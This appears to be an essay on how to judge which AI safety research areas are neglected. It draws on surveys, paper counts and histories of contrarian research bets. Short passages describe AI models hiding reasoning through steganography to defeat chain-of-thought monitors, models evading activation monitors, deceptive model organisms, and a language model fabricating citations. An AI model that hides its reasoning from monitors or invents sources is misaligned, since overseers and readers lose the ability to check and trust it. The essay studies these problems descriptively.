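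The best survey to start with is therefore the one that sampled the people whose behavior matters for the decision. An engineer who is afraid of joining a crowded topic needs to know what other newcomers will choose, so AE Studio's young sample may suit her better than the Summit's. The Summit's sample is more useful to a donor who wants to know what large funders will soon support. When two samples that share few members agree, as AE Studio's respondents and O'Brien's specialists did on the value of evaluations, the agreement is probably not just a result of how the respondents were recruited.

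However, some of the same people appear in more than one source. Michael Dickens, for example, sat on CaML's panel and also reviewed 34 areas of AI safety work for Rethink Priorities. A reader who found a similar opinion in both might count his view twice.

### When most leaders name the same gap

Dickens's review concluded that the field neglects policy advocacy and communication. He argued that neither technical nor policy research reduces risk until governments and companies act on it. The Summit attendees also put advocacy first. Three of the 17 people in *Big Picture AI Safety* had complained that the field had long underestimated public outreach and policy.

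Concern about concentrated power also extends beyond the Summit. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts about 24 risks. There were more than 270 experts, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts gave power centralization more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030, even assuming that people take practical steps to reduce the harm. This was among the five highest estimates, and all 24 risks got more than 5 percent. If the risks were independent, that would imply at least a 71 percent chance of one or more catastrophes by 2030, so it is safer to rely on the ranking than on the percentages.

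When 43 of 59 leaders want more work on a risk, they haven't overlooked it. It may still be neglected, since leaders can agree that something needs more people without supplying any. Suppose 10 people now work on preventing AI-enabled human takeover and the subject could use 50. If each of the 43 leaders reassigns one person to it, there will be 53, and a newcomer who spends a year preparing to fill the gap will arrive after it has been filled. If each leader waits for someone else to act, there will still be 10.

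A gap can also stay open because it is hard to fill. *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, by the AI security company Irregular, ranked priorities in AI security. Many of the most important were also among the hardest to carry out, and often needed AI companies and governments to work together. A lone researcher can do little about a gap like that, however many experts point to it. Attendees at the Summit broadly agreed that the field lacked talented people more than money. If they are right, someone with years of government experience could be very useful in policy work, even though everyone already knows it needs more people, while a recent machine learning graduate might not be.

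Broad agreement that one area is neglected can lead to the neglect of another. If funders act on the Summit attendees' answers and move money from work on misaligned AI to work on human misuse of power, misaligned AI could become the neglected area within a few years. The attendees who expected AGI soonest would consider that a serious mistake.

Someone modeling consensus to find blind spots would have to look at what these surveys mostly leave out. AE Studio took its research categories from the Shallow Review, O'Brien and colleagues drew theirs largely from recent papers, and the Summit's organizers wrote a fixed list. The open-ended answers are a more promising place to look. When AE Studio asked what the field was neglecting, respondents suggested bringing in cognitive psychologists and behavioral scientists, and studying AI that works more like a brain.

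An idea that two of 125 people propose is more likely to be one the field has overlooked than an idea that 43 of 59 endorse, but it is also more likely to be bad.

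## Records of which research gets done and why some is neglected

A person can count what researchers work on instead of asking them what the field is missing. Several groups have compiled lists of papers, projects and staff, which are a better guide to where effort goes than anyone's impressions.

### A catalogue of 70 agendas

The most detailed list is *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), by the consultancy Arb Research. Arb gathered more than 3,000 links to papers and posts, mostly from the year to November 2025, and sorted about 800 links into some 70 research agendas. It spent only about two hours on each entry, but asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best. It also estimated the number of full-time staff for most agendas.

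| Agenda | Papers and posts | Estimated staff |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking current models to find failures) | 57 | Over 100 |
| Sparse coding (splitting a network's activity into separate concepts) | 44 | 50–100 |
| Reverse-engineering networks | 33 | 100–200 |
| Control | 22 | 5–50 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | 17 | 10–100 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of agents) | 6 | 3 |
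| Guaranteed-safe AI (systems with mathematical proofs of safety) | 5 | 10–100 |
| Steganography tests | 5 | 1–10 |

The theoretical agendas are small. Arb Research lists nine and estimates staff numbers for eight of them, none with more than ten people. Together the eight have between 14 and 73 people, or fewer if some people work on several agendas. Reverse-engineering alone has 100 to 200 people.

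The number of papers is a poor measure of effort. The three people on the learning-theoretic agenda produced two papers or posts each, while reverse-engineering produced one for every three to six people. The staff estimates are also rough, so a newcomer deciding whether to work on control can't tell from them whether five or fifty people already do.

A researcher can find more interesting gaps by looking for popular work that depends on something few people study. For example, many AI models reason in writing before they answer, and chain-of-thought monitoring means reading that text for signs of deception. It works only if models don't use steganography, which means hiding messages in innocent-looking text. Between 10 and 100 people work on monitoring, but only 1 to 10 test for hidden messages. If models learn to hide their reasoning, many monitoring projects could fail together.

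Before deciding this is a real gap, she should look under neighboring headings. The red-teaming list, for example, includes a paper on whether language models can learn to evade another kind of monitor, which examines their internal activity. People who work on monitoring might also test for hidden messages themselves.

Arb Research used only public information and left out policy and misuse. It admits that it will "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", meaning problems on which people can already write a paper. An idea that researchers are discussing only in a private document would look the same as an idea nobody has had.

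The review also contained errors. Someone from AE Studio reported that all three papers listed under the company's neglected-approaches program had invented titles, although the links led to real work. The entry also cited a critique that did not exist. Arb Research had used language models for parts of the work, and the commenter suspected that one had made up the titles and the critique. An invented critique is especially harmful here because readers may conclude that experts have already examined an approach and found it flawed.

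### Counts that disagree

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They put 39 percent under improving human feedback and 24 percent under mechanistic interpretability. Only one paper was about "model organisms", which are models that researchers make deceptive or otherwise dangerous in order to study them. They found none about control or about multi-agent safety, which concerns what happens when AI systems interact.

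That last zero was partly a result of the search method used for IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. The search covered the companies' websites and papers with safety terms in the title and a first author from one of the companies. It missed Melting Pot, a set of tests that DeepMind had developed for cooperation between AI agents. A bug in the code had also excluded relevant papers at first, and the paper's summary page gives the earlier total of 61.

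Delaney and colleagues also asked what a company would gain from each kind of research, since companies don't publish everything they do. If AI systems from several companies cause an accident together, it may be unclear whom to blame, so no single company gains much by preventing it. A company that shows its models can become deceptive may invite regulation or lawsuits. The researchers therefore expected companies to keep neglecting multi-agent safety, model organisms, and attempts to replace today's AI with something safer by design. They expected more work on control if outsiders showed it was promising.

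A year later, they looked right about control. Arb Research listed 22 papers and posts on it and named all three companies among the groups involved. Multi-agent safety was still a small field, with about 10 people working on theory and 10 to 15 on tools. But they seem to have underestimated companies' interest in model organisms, so incentives predicted only some of the gaps. In 2025 Anthropic tested lie detectors on a collection of dishonest models, and OpenAI studied why training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave in general.

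In the newest survey, *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten academic conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of the total. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 761 were about interpretability, 422 about red-teaming, 398 about alignment training and only two about control.

Someone using this map alone would think almost nobody works on control, though much of Redwood's staff does. Control researchers often publish on forums and preprint sites instead of waiting for a conference. Silva and Oduro also gave each paper a single category, so a paper that tests a safeguard against an uncooperative model might count as red-teaming rather than control.

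Falling shares can mislead too. Agent foundations, the attempt to define ideas such as agency and optimization mathematically, fell from 17.6 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6 percent in 2025. The number of papers on it rose from about six to about eight, while the total number of safety papers grew from 34 to 1,282. Researchers at these conferences kept working on the topic, but the people who joined the field worked on other things.

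Staff counts have similar problems. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the field at about 600 people in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other work. The author assigned each organization to one category, so all 40 people counted at Anthropic are listed under interpretability, where they make up a third of the category. Arb Research lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic, only one of which is an interpretability team. A commenter noticed that the author's estimates for past years rose with each revision, and suggested that the current ones might be 50 to 100 percent too low. Arb Research counts more than 500 people, mostly at AI companies, working on "iterative alignment" alone, which means adjusting models' behavior through training. The number of technical researchers is 600 or well over 1,000, depending largely on whether these people are included.

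### Gaps that the categories hide

A topic can also be missing because of how people define the field. Silva and Oduro found that only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race and that none named Black communities. They argue that the field treats harm to some people as catastrophe and harm to others as mere bias. They acknowledge that the counts are low partly because they had classified most work on social bias as ethics rather than safety. So they also examined the wording of 254 papers about race, whatever their category, and found that only three described racial harm in the language of safety.

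Whether this is a gap in AI safety depends on what the field is for. Someone who thinks the field should prevent only the most extreme dangers can answer that other researchers already study discrimination. But the example shows why a person looking for blind spots should read papers from outside the field. A list of research topics omits any that its compilers decided belong elsewhere.

She could also sort papers by method instead of topic. About 94 percent of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's collection relied on automated measurements, about 1 percent studied people, and fewer than 1 percent examined AI systems already in use. Scalable oversight, for example, could have plenty of papers but very few that test real people, even though it depends on how well people can judge an AI's work.

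### Wentworth on why people choose easy problems

In an old joke, a drunk loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. John Wentworth (johnswentworth, who listed newcomers' usual bad ideas) thinks most AI safety researchers do the same. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he mostly takes this as given, refers doubters to earlier posts, and tries to explain how it happened.

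His main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months trying to get an AI to reveal what it knows even when its answers would mislead people. She comes to understand why this is hard, realizes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges. He soon has some small results that anyone can see, so he carries on and funders keep paying him, although nobody can easily measure whether he has made humanity safer.

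To illustrate how strong this effect could be, suppose 50 newcomers start on a hard problem and 50 on an easy one. Each year, 80 percent of those on the easy problem get enough results to continue, compared with 20 percent of those on the hard one. After two years, 32 people are still working on the easy problem and 2 on the hard one, even if everyone thinks the hard one matters more.

Wentworth thinks a similar process affects companies. An executive who wants to win the race to AGI hears from two safety thinkers, one who considers racing incompatible with safety and one whose views might allow it. The executive adopts the second thinker's views, and the company gradually makes them even more convenient.

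He also thinks people flinch away from hard problems. A third newcomer, Carol, realizes that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders how to solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier. Afterward she justifies the switch, perhaps by saying that partial progress is still useful or that future AI will handle the hard part. Often she doesn't need to justify it, because her friends already treat her work as useful.

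Wentworth proposes recruiting people who can make progress on the hard problems. He thinks this takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of someone with a physics PhD, though not the degree itself, which he doesn't have. He blames effective altruist student clubs for bringing in mostly undergraduates without that background. He would also like the new recruits to form a largely separate community, so they don't pick up the current field's habits.

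### Comparing real research with an ideal

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, agreed that most work on aligning present-day models is streetlighting but accused Wentworth of a "nirvana fallacy", rejecting something real because it falls short of an unattainable ideal. Gao compared alignment with the effort to make AI more capable. Some older researchers had insisted that neural networks only imitated the surface of language and made no progress toward real understanding. Gao said this belief was reasonable but turned out to be wrong. He estimated that at least 90 percent of the papers at a leading machine-learning conference contribute nothing toward AGI, but the field has advanced alarmingly fast anyway.

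Wentworth replied that, since any field produces a lot of bad research, his complaint was about which work becomes popular. Gao answered that AI capabilities research had had the same problem. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and hardly anyone noticed the paper showing how predictably such models improve with size.

Wentworth and Gao agreed more than the post suggests. Wentworth thought interpretability could plausibly solve the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. But he considered Gao's other examples of promising work, including model organisms and scalable oversight, basically useless for aligning AI much smarter than people. Their remaining disagreement was therefore about what superhuman AI will be like and what people can learn about it from today's experiments.

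A reviewer who returned to the post a year later thought much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible, because people should favor problems they can make progress on. The reviewer also thought Wentworth had misjudged the technical background of MATS scholars and that recruiting smarter people was not an interesting proposal. Another reviewer found the account of flinching insightful but thought researchers with good taste can do excellent work by following their curiosity, without working directly on the hardest problem.

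Adam Shai, an interpretability researcher who disagrees with much mainstream work, said that critics like him need to show the mainstream is wrong or do better work themselves. He warned against settling into the role of the outsider who never makes progress. One commenter replied that mainstream work can be valuable even if an extra person would contribute more by working on theory, where there are far fewer researchers.

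Wentworth's selection model is plausible, but he acknowledges that it doesn't prove his point, since the easy problems might also be the right ones. People would also leave the hard problem at the same rate if it were hopeless. The model does undermine the habit of treating popularity as evidence. If researchers stay wherever they can publish, a topic can become crowded because it produces papers, whether or not it reduces the risk.

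### A small and closed community

A topic may also go unnoticed because the people who understand it never meet the people who fund AI safety. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field that built its own training programs, forums and funders, largely outside universities. Many of its members live, work and socialize together in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, argues that this insularity concentrates research on a few ideas.

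David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at the usual conferences. One reason they gave was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Language-processing researchers complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability kept reinventing existing methods. Critics of research on scheming (AI systems secretly working against people) worried that a small group of authors who already expected AGI soon would read too much into their results. The critics compared this with research on apes' language abilities some 50 years ago, when hopeful researchers made similar mistakes.

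The defense of this closeness is that it saves time. Alex Altair, who was choosing members for a new research team, said it was much easier to hire someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, said that even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Peer review is also often poor, because overworked reviewers hand the job to chatbots. Slow publication and poor reviewing are good reasons to publish before review, but weaker reasons to avoid outside criticism altogether, since a researcher can post a paper immediately and still send it to a critic in another discipline.

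Companies also create barriers to research. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for anything unflattering, and that people avoided projects they didn't expect to get permission to publish. Outsiders who count papers can't tell whether nobody thought of a project or someone decided it wasn't worth the trouble.

Co-authorship data support the picture of a divided research world. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83 percent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. Just 5 percent of papers provided more than 85 percent of the connections between the two. Removing the 200 best-connected researchers from the network raised the share of collaborations within one side to 90 percent.

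The 83 percent figure probably overstates the separation. Roytburg and Miller labeled authors by the keywords in their papers, and coauthors share the keywords of their joint papers, so their labels will tend to match. The small number of people connecting the two sides is more worrying. If a handful of them change jobs, a method that ethics researchers use every day might never reach anyone in safety.

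### What other sciences reward

AI safety researchers favor low-risk topics, as researchers in other fields do. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2015), Jacob Foster, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans examined more than six million biomedical and chemical papers published between 1934 and 2008. They built a network of chemicals, linking two when a paper's abstract mentioned both. They could then see whether a new paper introduced a chemical, connected two for the first time, or returned to a known connection. More than 60 percent of the papers made no new connection, and the mix of strategies changed little over the decades.

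Innovative papers received more citations on average, but not enough to make up for the greater risk of having nothing to publish. For example, if a conventional project has a 90 percent chance of producing a paper with 10 citations, and a risky one a 40 percent chance of producing a paper with 15, the conventional project earns 9 citations on average and the risky one 6. Foster and his coauthors found that prizewinners had taken more risks, so they suggest that scientists who take risks are hoping for exceptional success. However, a database of published papers leaves out failed projects, so the researchers had to infer how large the risk was.

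In a related study that year, Rzhetsky, Evans and two colleagues simulated thousands of ways to explore the same kind of network. They found that scientists' usual caution worked well when a subject was new but slowed discovery once it matured, and that science would advance faster if people took more risks and published their failures. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) describes two remedies Evans proposed. Institutions could reward whole groups, as Bell Labs once did, or fund individual scientists without tying the money to a project. Coefficient Giving's large grant to Resolution resembles the first, and Ngo's gifts to people whose thinking he admires resemble the second.

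One scientist told Inside Science that gradual progress and combining existing results may sometimes matter more than disruptive innovation. But he thought that very little innovative research could pass a review by 30 established scientists.

Novel work also takes longer to get noticed. In *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2017), Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan examined more than 600,000 papers from 2001. They called a paper novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to combinations of distant subjects. About 11 percent of papers made any new combination. The most novel papers were more likely than others to be among the top 1 percent by citations over the long run, but less likely in the first few years. They also tended to appear in less prestigious journals, and their extra citations came mostly from other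 fields.

If AI safety follows this pattern, a funder who judges a one-year grant by the attention it attracted will usually underrate unfamiliar work. Someone who expects AGI within a few years may reasonably reply that work nobody notices for a decade will come too late to help. The funder could reduce the delay by paying other researchers to read and test the new work immediately.

Influential people can discourage newcomers even when they don't mean to. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied 452 leading life scientists who died while still active. They compared each scientist's subfields with similar ones whose leaders were still alive. After a scientist died, their collaborators published about a fifth fewer papers in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the scientist published about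 8 percent more. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to be highly cited.

Few of the scientists who died had been able to block rivals through journals or grant committees, so Azoulay and his coauthors think outsiders had mostly been reluctant to challenge them. Fewer newcomers entered fields where the survivors formed a close-knit group. Because the deaths were unplanned, this is better evidence than a simple comparison of open and closed fields would be, though an 8 percent increase is modest. It suggests that when nobody challenges a prominent AI safety researcher's approach, part of the reason may be reluctance rather than agreement.

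### Finding out why a topic is neglected

Few people may work on a topic because researchers have overlooked it, because they have rejected it, or because working on it is bad for a career. Someone considering a topic can look for signs of each reason.

| What to check | Overlooked | Rejected | Badly rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| What nearby researchers answer when asked about it | They haven't considered it | Several give the same objection | They hope someone else will do it |
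| Earlier work | None, or only in another discipline | Failed attempts or detailed critiques | A few papers by people with secure jobs |
| Why people left | Nobody had started | They think the approach can't work | They ran out of money or needed quicker results |
| What happens when money arrives | People first have to learn the topic | Knowledgeable people still decline | Qualified people apply at once |

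No single sign is enough to show why a research topic is neglected, because people may invent an objection to an idea they have never considered, and applicants may relabel their existing work to fit a new grant. People who left the topic are usually the most informative, because they know it and no longer need to defend it. A researcher studying the neglect should ask them what result would have made them stay.

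Multi-agent safety research seems poorly rewarded. The companies haven't overlooked it, since DeepMind has a team on related questions and senior figures at Anthropic and Google DeepMind sit on the board of a foundation that supports such research. But the unclear blame that Delaney and colleagues describe gives each company less reason to do the research itself. A donor who paid for the work would probably help more than another post explaining why it matters.

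One group may reject a method that others continue to study, as happened with sparse coding. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results from one version of the method and gave it lower priority. Arb Research still counted 44 papers and posts on sparse coding that year, more than on almost any other agenda. A newcomer should read the team's reasons, but she can't assume that the field has given up on the method or that nobody else would be working on it.

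The neglect of agent foundations is harder to explain. The field hasn't overlooked it, since MIRI worked on it for years. Wentworth would say that it is badly rewarded, because people like Alice leave before they make progress. AE Studio's respondents rated theoretical work lowest, which looks more like rejection. MIRI moved away because it had become pessimistic that such research would produce significant results in time. That objection is about timing, and it would be much weaker if AI arrived later than MIRI expected or if, as Resolution hopes, AI systems made theoretical research much faster. A proof that the central ideas were confused would count against the topic in either case.

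## Case histories of neglected research bets

Nobody can yet say whether the field was right to leave agent foundations to a handful of people, but some older bets have run long enough to judge, at least in part. We cover seven here, three from outside AI safety and four from within it. For each, we ask how its backers formed their view, why most experts disagreed, who funded it, how long it took and how it ended. We also ask what a sensible observer could have known at the time, which is easy to overestimate in hindsight.

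### Neural networks, 1969 to 2012

A neural network consists of many simple units and learns by adjusting the strength of the connections between them. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built an early one, the perceptron, which learned to sort patterns into classes. Rosenblatt, like Geoffrey Hinton later, reasoned that brains are intelligent and learn by changing the connections between cells, so a machine might do the same. But most AI researchers came to prefer symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for a computer to reason with.

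The best-known argument against neural networks came from Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT, whose 1969 book *Perceptrons* proved limits on what simple networks could do. A unit in such a network multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold t. No choice of weights makes a single unit fire when exactly one of two inputs is on and stay silent otherwise. When both inputs are off, the sum is 0, so t can't be negative if the unit is to stay silent. For the unit to fire when either input is on alone, each weight must exceed t. But then the two weights together exceed 2t, which is at least t, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on.

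A network with a second layer can compute exclusive-or, which a single-layer perceptron cannot. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and a final unit fires only when the first unit is on and the second is off. Researchers knew this in 1969, but they had no good way to train the inner layer. Minsky and Papert wrote that they expected the study of multilayer networks to be "sterile", though they called this an intuition that deserved research. A careful reader could have seen that their proof covered only single-layer networks and that their case against multilayer ones was a guess.

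Historians disagree about how much Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* mattered. IISc Connect's *The Perceptron* describes a long hiatus in which funding fell, made worse by Rosenblatt's death in 1971. Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* also blames exaggerated early claims, weak electronics and government cuts. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argues that the official verdict against neural networks reflected the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own authorities and funding system, and that people rewrote the history after neural networks revived in the late 1980s. Papert, in *One AI or Many?*, called the standard version "a romantic story". The popular account of why a field dropped an idea may therefore mislead someone modeling the consensus.

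In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, which works backward from a network's errors to calculate how to adjust each connection, including those in the inner layers. This answered the main technical objection, but most researchers weren't persuaded. On the small datasets available in the 1990s and early 2000s, rival methods often worked as well and were easier to analyze. Bell Labs funded Yann LeCun's networks, which banks used to read handwritten checks, and from 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research funded a small program under Hinton.

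In 2012 Hinton and two students entered a contest to identify the objects in photographs. They had trained a neural network on 1.2 million images using two graphics cards made for video games. The correct label was missing from its top five guesses 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Within a few years most researchers in computer vision had switched to neural networks.

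More money in the 1970s might not have brought this about much sooner. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy* argues that networks twenty years earlier would probably have needed more silicon than anyone could afford. If the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every two years, it grew about three-million-fold between 1969 and 2012. An observer in 2005 could have known that networks with inner layers were trainable, that banks relied on them and that computers kept getting cheaper, but nobody knew how much data and computing would be enough. The evidence was a good reason to keep a few groups working on neural networks, but only a weak reason to move the whole field to them.

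### Messenger RNA and Katalin Karikó

Cells copy instructions from DNA into messenger RNA (mRNA) and make proteins from the copy. If doctors could deliver the right mRNA, a patient's own cells could make a drug or a vaccine. The Hungarian biochemist Katalin Karikó pursued this idea at the University of Pennsylvania from 1989, when most people interested in genetic medicine were excited about DNA. Deák, Pardi and Miklósi (2023), in *Innovation in the 21st century*, list reasons to prefer mRNA. Cells start using it within minutes, its effects are temporary because it soon breaks down, and it can't insert itself into the patient's genome.

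mRNA provoked inflammation and broke down too fast, and until the 2010s nobody had a safe and effective way to get it into cells in the body. Related technologies had also disappointed. DNA vaccines had largely fallen short of the hopes of the 1990s, and Merck closed its HIV vaccine program after a 2007 trial in which its vaccine, carried by a modified virus, had no effect and may have made some infections worse. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, thinks experts were wrong to give mRNA such poor odds, but calls their judgment "arguably a reasonable evaluation" given the facts they had.

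Karikó's department judged scientists by the grant money they brought in per square foot of laboratory, and she brought in almost none. After repeated rejections, the university demoted her in 1995, according to the Academy of Achievement. She was able to continue her research because two colleagues, the cardiologist Elliot Barnathan and then the neurosurgeon David Langer, found room for her in their labs. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Penn official once told Katalin Karikó she was not of faculty* (2023) recounts that Barnathan was about to readvertise the job in his lab when she phoned his secretary and asked for him to look at her application again.

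She later joined the immunologist Drew Weissman, and they investigated mRNA as a possible HIV vaccine. They noticed that another kind of RNA didn't set off the immune system and contained many more chemically modified building blocks. In 2005 they reported that putting modified building blocks into mRNA greatly reduced the inflammation. Leading journals had rejected the paper as an "incremental improvement", and for years other scientists cited it only a few times a year. The university licensed the patents to a small laboratory supplier for $300,000. The university has since earned more than $1 billion in royalties from the discoveries.

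In 1995 there were good reasons to doubt that mRNA could work as a therapy, along with some encouraging results, such as an experiment in which mice made protein from injected mRNA. By the end of 2005, one of the main objections had a published answer, but most people seem to have remembered only the negative conclusion and not the objections behind it. Twenty years after many researchers had given up on mRNA, reviewers still turned down one of Karikó's proposals because "mRNA is not suitable for therapy, as it is immediately degraded".

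mRNA technology had more support than Karikó did. *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* counts $337 million in US public funding before the pandemic. The National Institutes of Health supplied $116 million of it, and defense and biosecurity agencies supplied the rest. Private investors funded the two main companies, BioNTech and Moderna, for about ten years while they had no product, according to *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*. BioNTech, which Karikó joined in 2013, raised $270 million in 2018, but its public offering in October 2019 raised little more than half the amount it had originally sought.

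Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine the day after scientists published the virus's genome, and American regulators authorized the BioNTech-Pfizer vaccine eleven months later. The US government had backed several kinds of vaccine at once, and many experts had expected one from Oxford, which used a modified virus, to do better. The Nobel Assembly (2023) called Karikó and Weissman's prize-winning discoveries critical to the mRNA vaccines. In *Developing mRNA for therapy*, Karikó (2025) credits hundreds of scientists and counts 60 years from the discovery of mRNA to the first approved product.

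The Institute for Progress thinks the vaccines would have taken many more years without the pandemic. An observer in 2019 might still have called the bet a disappointment. The vaccines' success has not made the funding secure. Chandrabhatla, Narahari and colleagues (2026) report in *National Institutes of Health Funding for RNA Vaccine Research* that American support for the work has come under increased scrutiny.

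### Douglas Lenat and Cyc

In the 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote a program that rediscovered ideas in mathematics, such as prime numbers, and then ran out of interesting things to find. Its successor stalled too. Lenat concluded that programs get stuck because they lack common sense, and in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand. Lenat (1995) gives examples of the facts Cyc needed: people must be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. Once Cyc had enough of these facts, it was supposed to learn the rest by reading.

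Lenat had thought hard about why his own programs failed, so he was reasoning from the problem. He also saw a gap in the field, and wrote with his coauthors in 1985 that researchers had for years understood enough to start a project like Cyc but nobody had done it. Symbolic AI was respectable then, and Cyc was unusual because of its size. In Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc early, said that people considered it "incredibly courageous". The project became more contrarian as other researchers turned to systems that learn from data.

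| When Lenat predicted it | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | By about 2000, nobody would consider owning a computer without Cyc | Few people outside the project used it |
| 1990 | Cyc would be ready to learn mainly by reading in about 1995 | Staff went on entering knowledge by hand |
| 2001 | Cyc would have 100 million facts and rules by 2007 | It had about 30 million by 2022 |

Cyc took a total of $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, according to Yuxi Liu's history of the project, quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025). The money works out to about $7 per fact or rule. At that price, reaching 100 million facts and rules would have cost almost $470 million more, with no guarantee that this would be enough.

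A consortium of American technology companies, formed in response to Japan's AI program, paid for the first decade of Cyc. Lenat then founded a company, Cycorp, which relied on military and commercial contracts. MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005) praised this arrangement, noting that most venture capitalists would have written off their investment long before. Karikó would have benefited from such patient funding. But she could also test her work by putting mRNA into cells and seeing whether they made the protein, while Cycorp's contracts gave Lenat no comparable test. Customers paid for help with their data, and their satisfaction when it improved was little evidence of whether Cyc was approaching general intelligence.

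Outsiders couldn't test Cyc. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc had a lukewarm reception partly because it was a closed system. Observers in 1984 could hardly have known that computers would pick up common sense from enormous amounts of text, but by 1996 they could see that the first big deadline had passed and that Cyc hadn't proved itself in any public comparison.

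The project did produce useful things. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc flagged a possible case of insider trading after an organizational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other. Lenat was also right that AI needed common sense. Shortly before he died, he and Marcus argued in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023) that language models produce plausible but unreliable answers and should work alongside a formal reasoner such as Cyc. Mathematicians have since had great success pairing language models with programs that check proofs, so part of Lenat's idea may outlive the project.

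### The early case that AI could be dangerous

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could set off an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky and Bostrom later argued that such a machine could be disastrous if its goals differed from ours. In 2003, Bostrom gave the example of an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. None of them had a dangerous AI to study, so they reasoned almost entirely from first principles. Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of advanced AI, but he abandoned that plan after his own reasoning convinced him that AI was dangerous.

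A few rich individuals funded the research, including the entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins at first and later Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn. Most academics ignored the subject. David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently they wrote it off as "very fringe", and the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. In 2015 the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The skeptics had some reason for doubt, because AI couldn't yet do things a toddler can, its promoters had overpromised for decades, and the people raising the alarm mostly published outside journals and had made some bad predictions.

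The large donors came later. Holden Karnofsky, who went on to lead Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), published a long critique of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012 and advised against donating to it. By 2016 he had changed his mind about the risk from AI, and Open Philanthropy made it a priority, partly because so few others were funding the work.

In 2023 Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Saphra now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic", and applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years. So it took roughly two decades for people to widely accept that the danger should be taken seriously. Far fewer accept that AI will probably kill everyone, and nobody can test that claim safely.

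Winning the argument also had the side effect of encouraging AGI development. DeepMind's founders met Thiel, an early investor, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in building AGI. A donor in 2005 could have seen that the argument had no decisive rebuttal and that supporting a few people to examine it would be cheap. It would have been much harder to predict that the argument would also attract people to build the technology, although Wei Dai did worry that Yudkowsky's own plan to build AI would inspire competitors.

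### MIRI's mathematics and its turn to advocacy

Yudkowsky's institute took the name MIRI in 2013 and concentrated on agent foundations. Its researchers reasoned that nobody could check whether a real AI pursued a goal or accepted correction without a precise account of what each of these means for an ideal agent.

Their best-known result, from 2016, concerns uncertainty about mathematics. It seems reasonable to give a 10 percent chance that some distant digit of pi is a 7 before anyone has calculated it, even though the answer is already fixed. Ordinary probability theory doesn't explain this, because it treats everything that follows from the axioms as certain. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a procedure, called logical induction, that assigns such probabilities and improves them over time, though it is much too slow to use. They proved that no efficiently computable betting strategy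 could make unlimited profits against it while risking only a limited amount.

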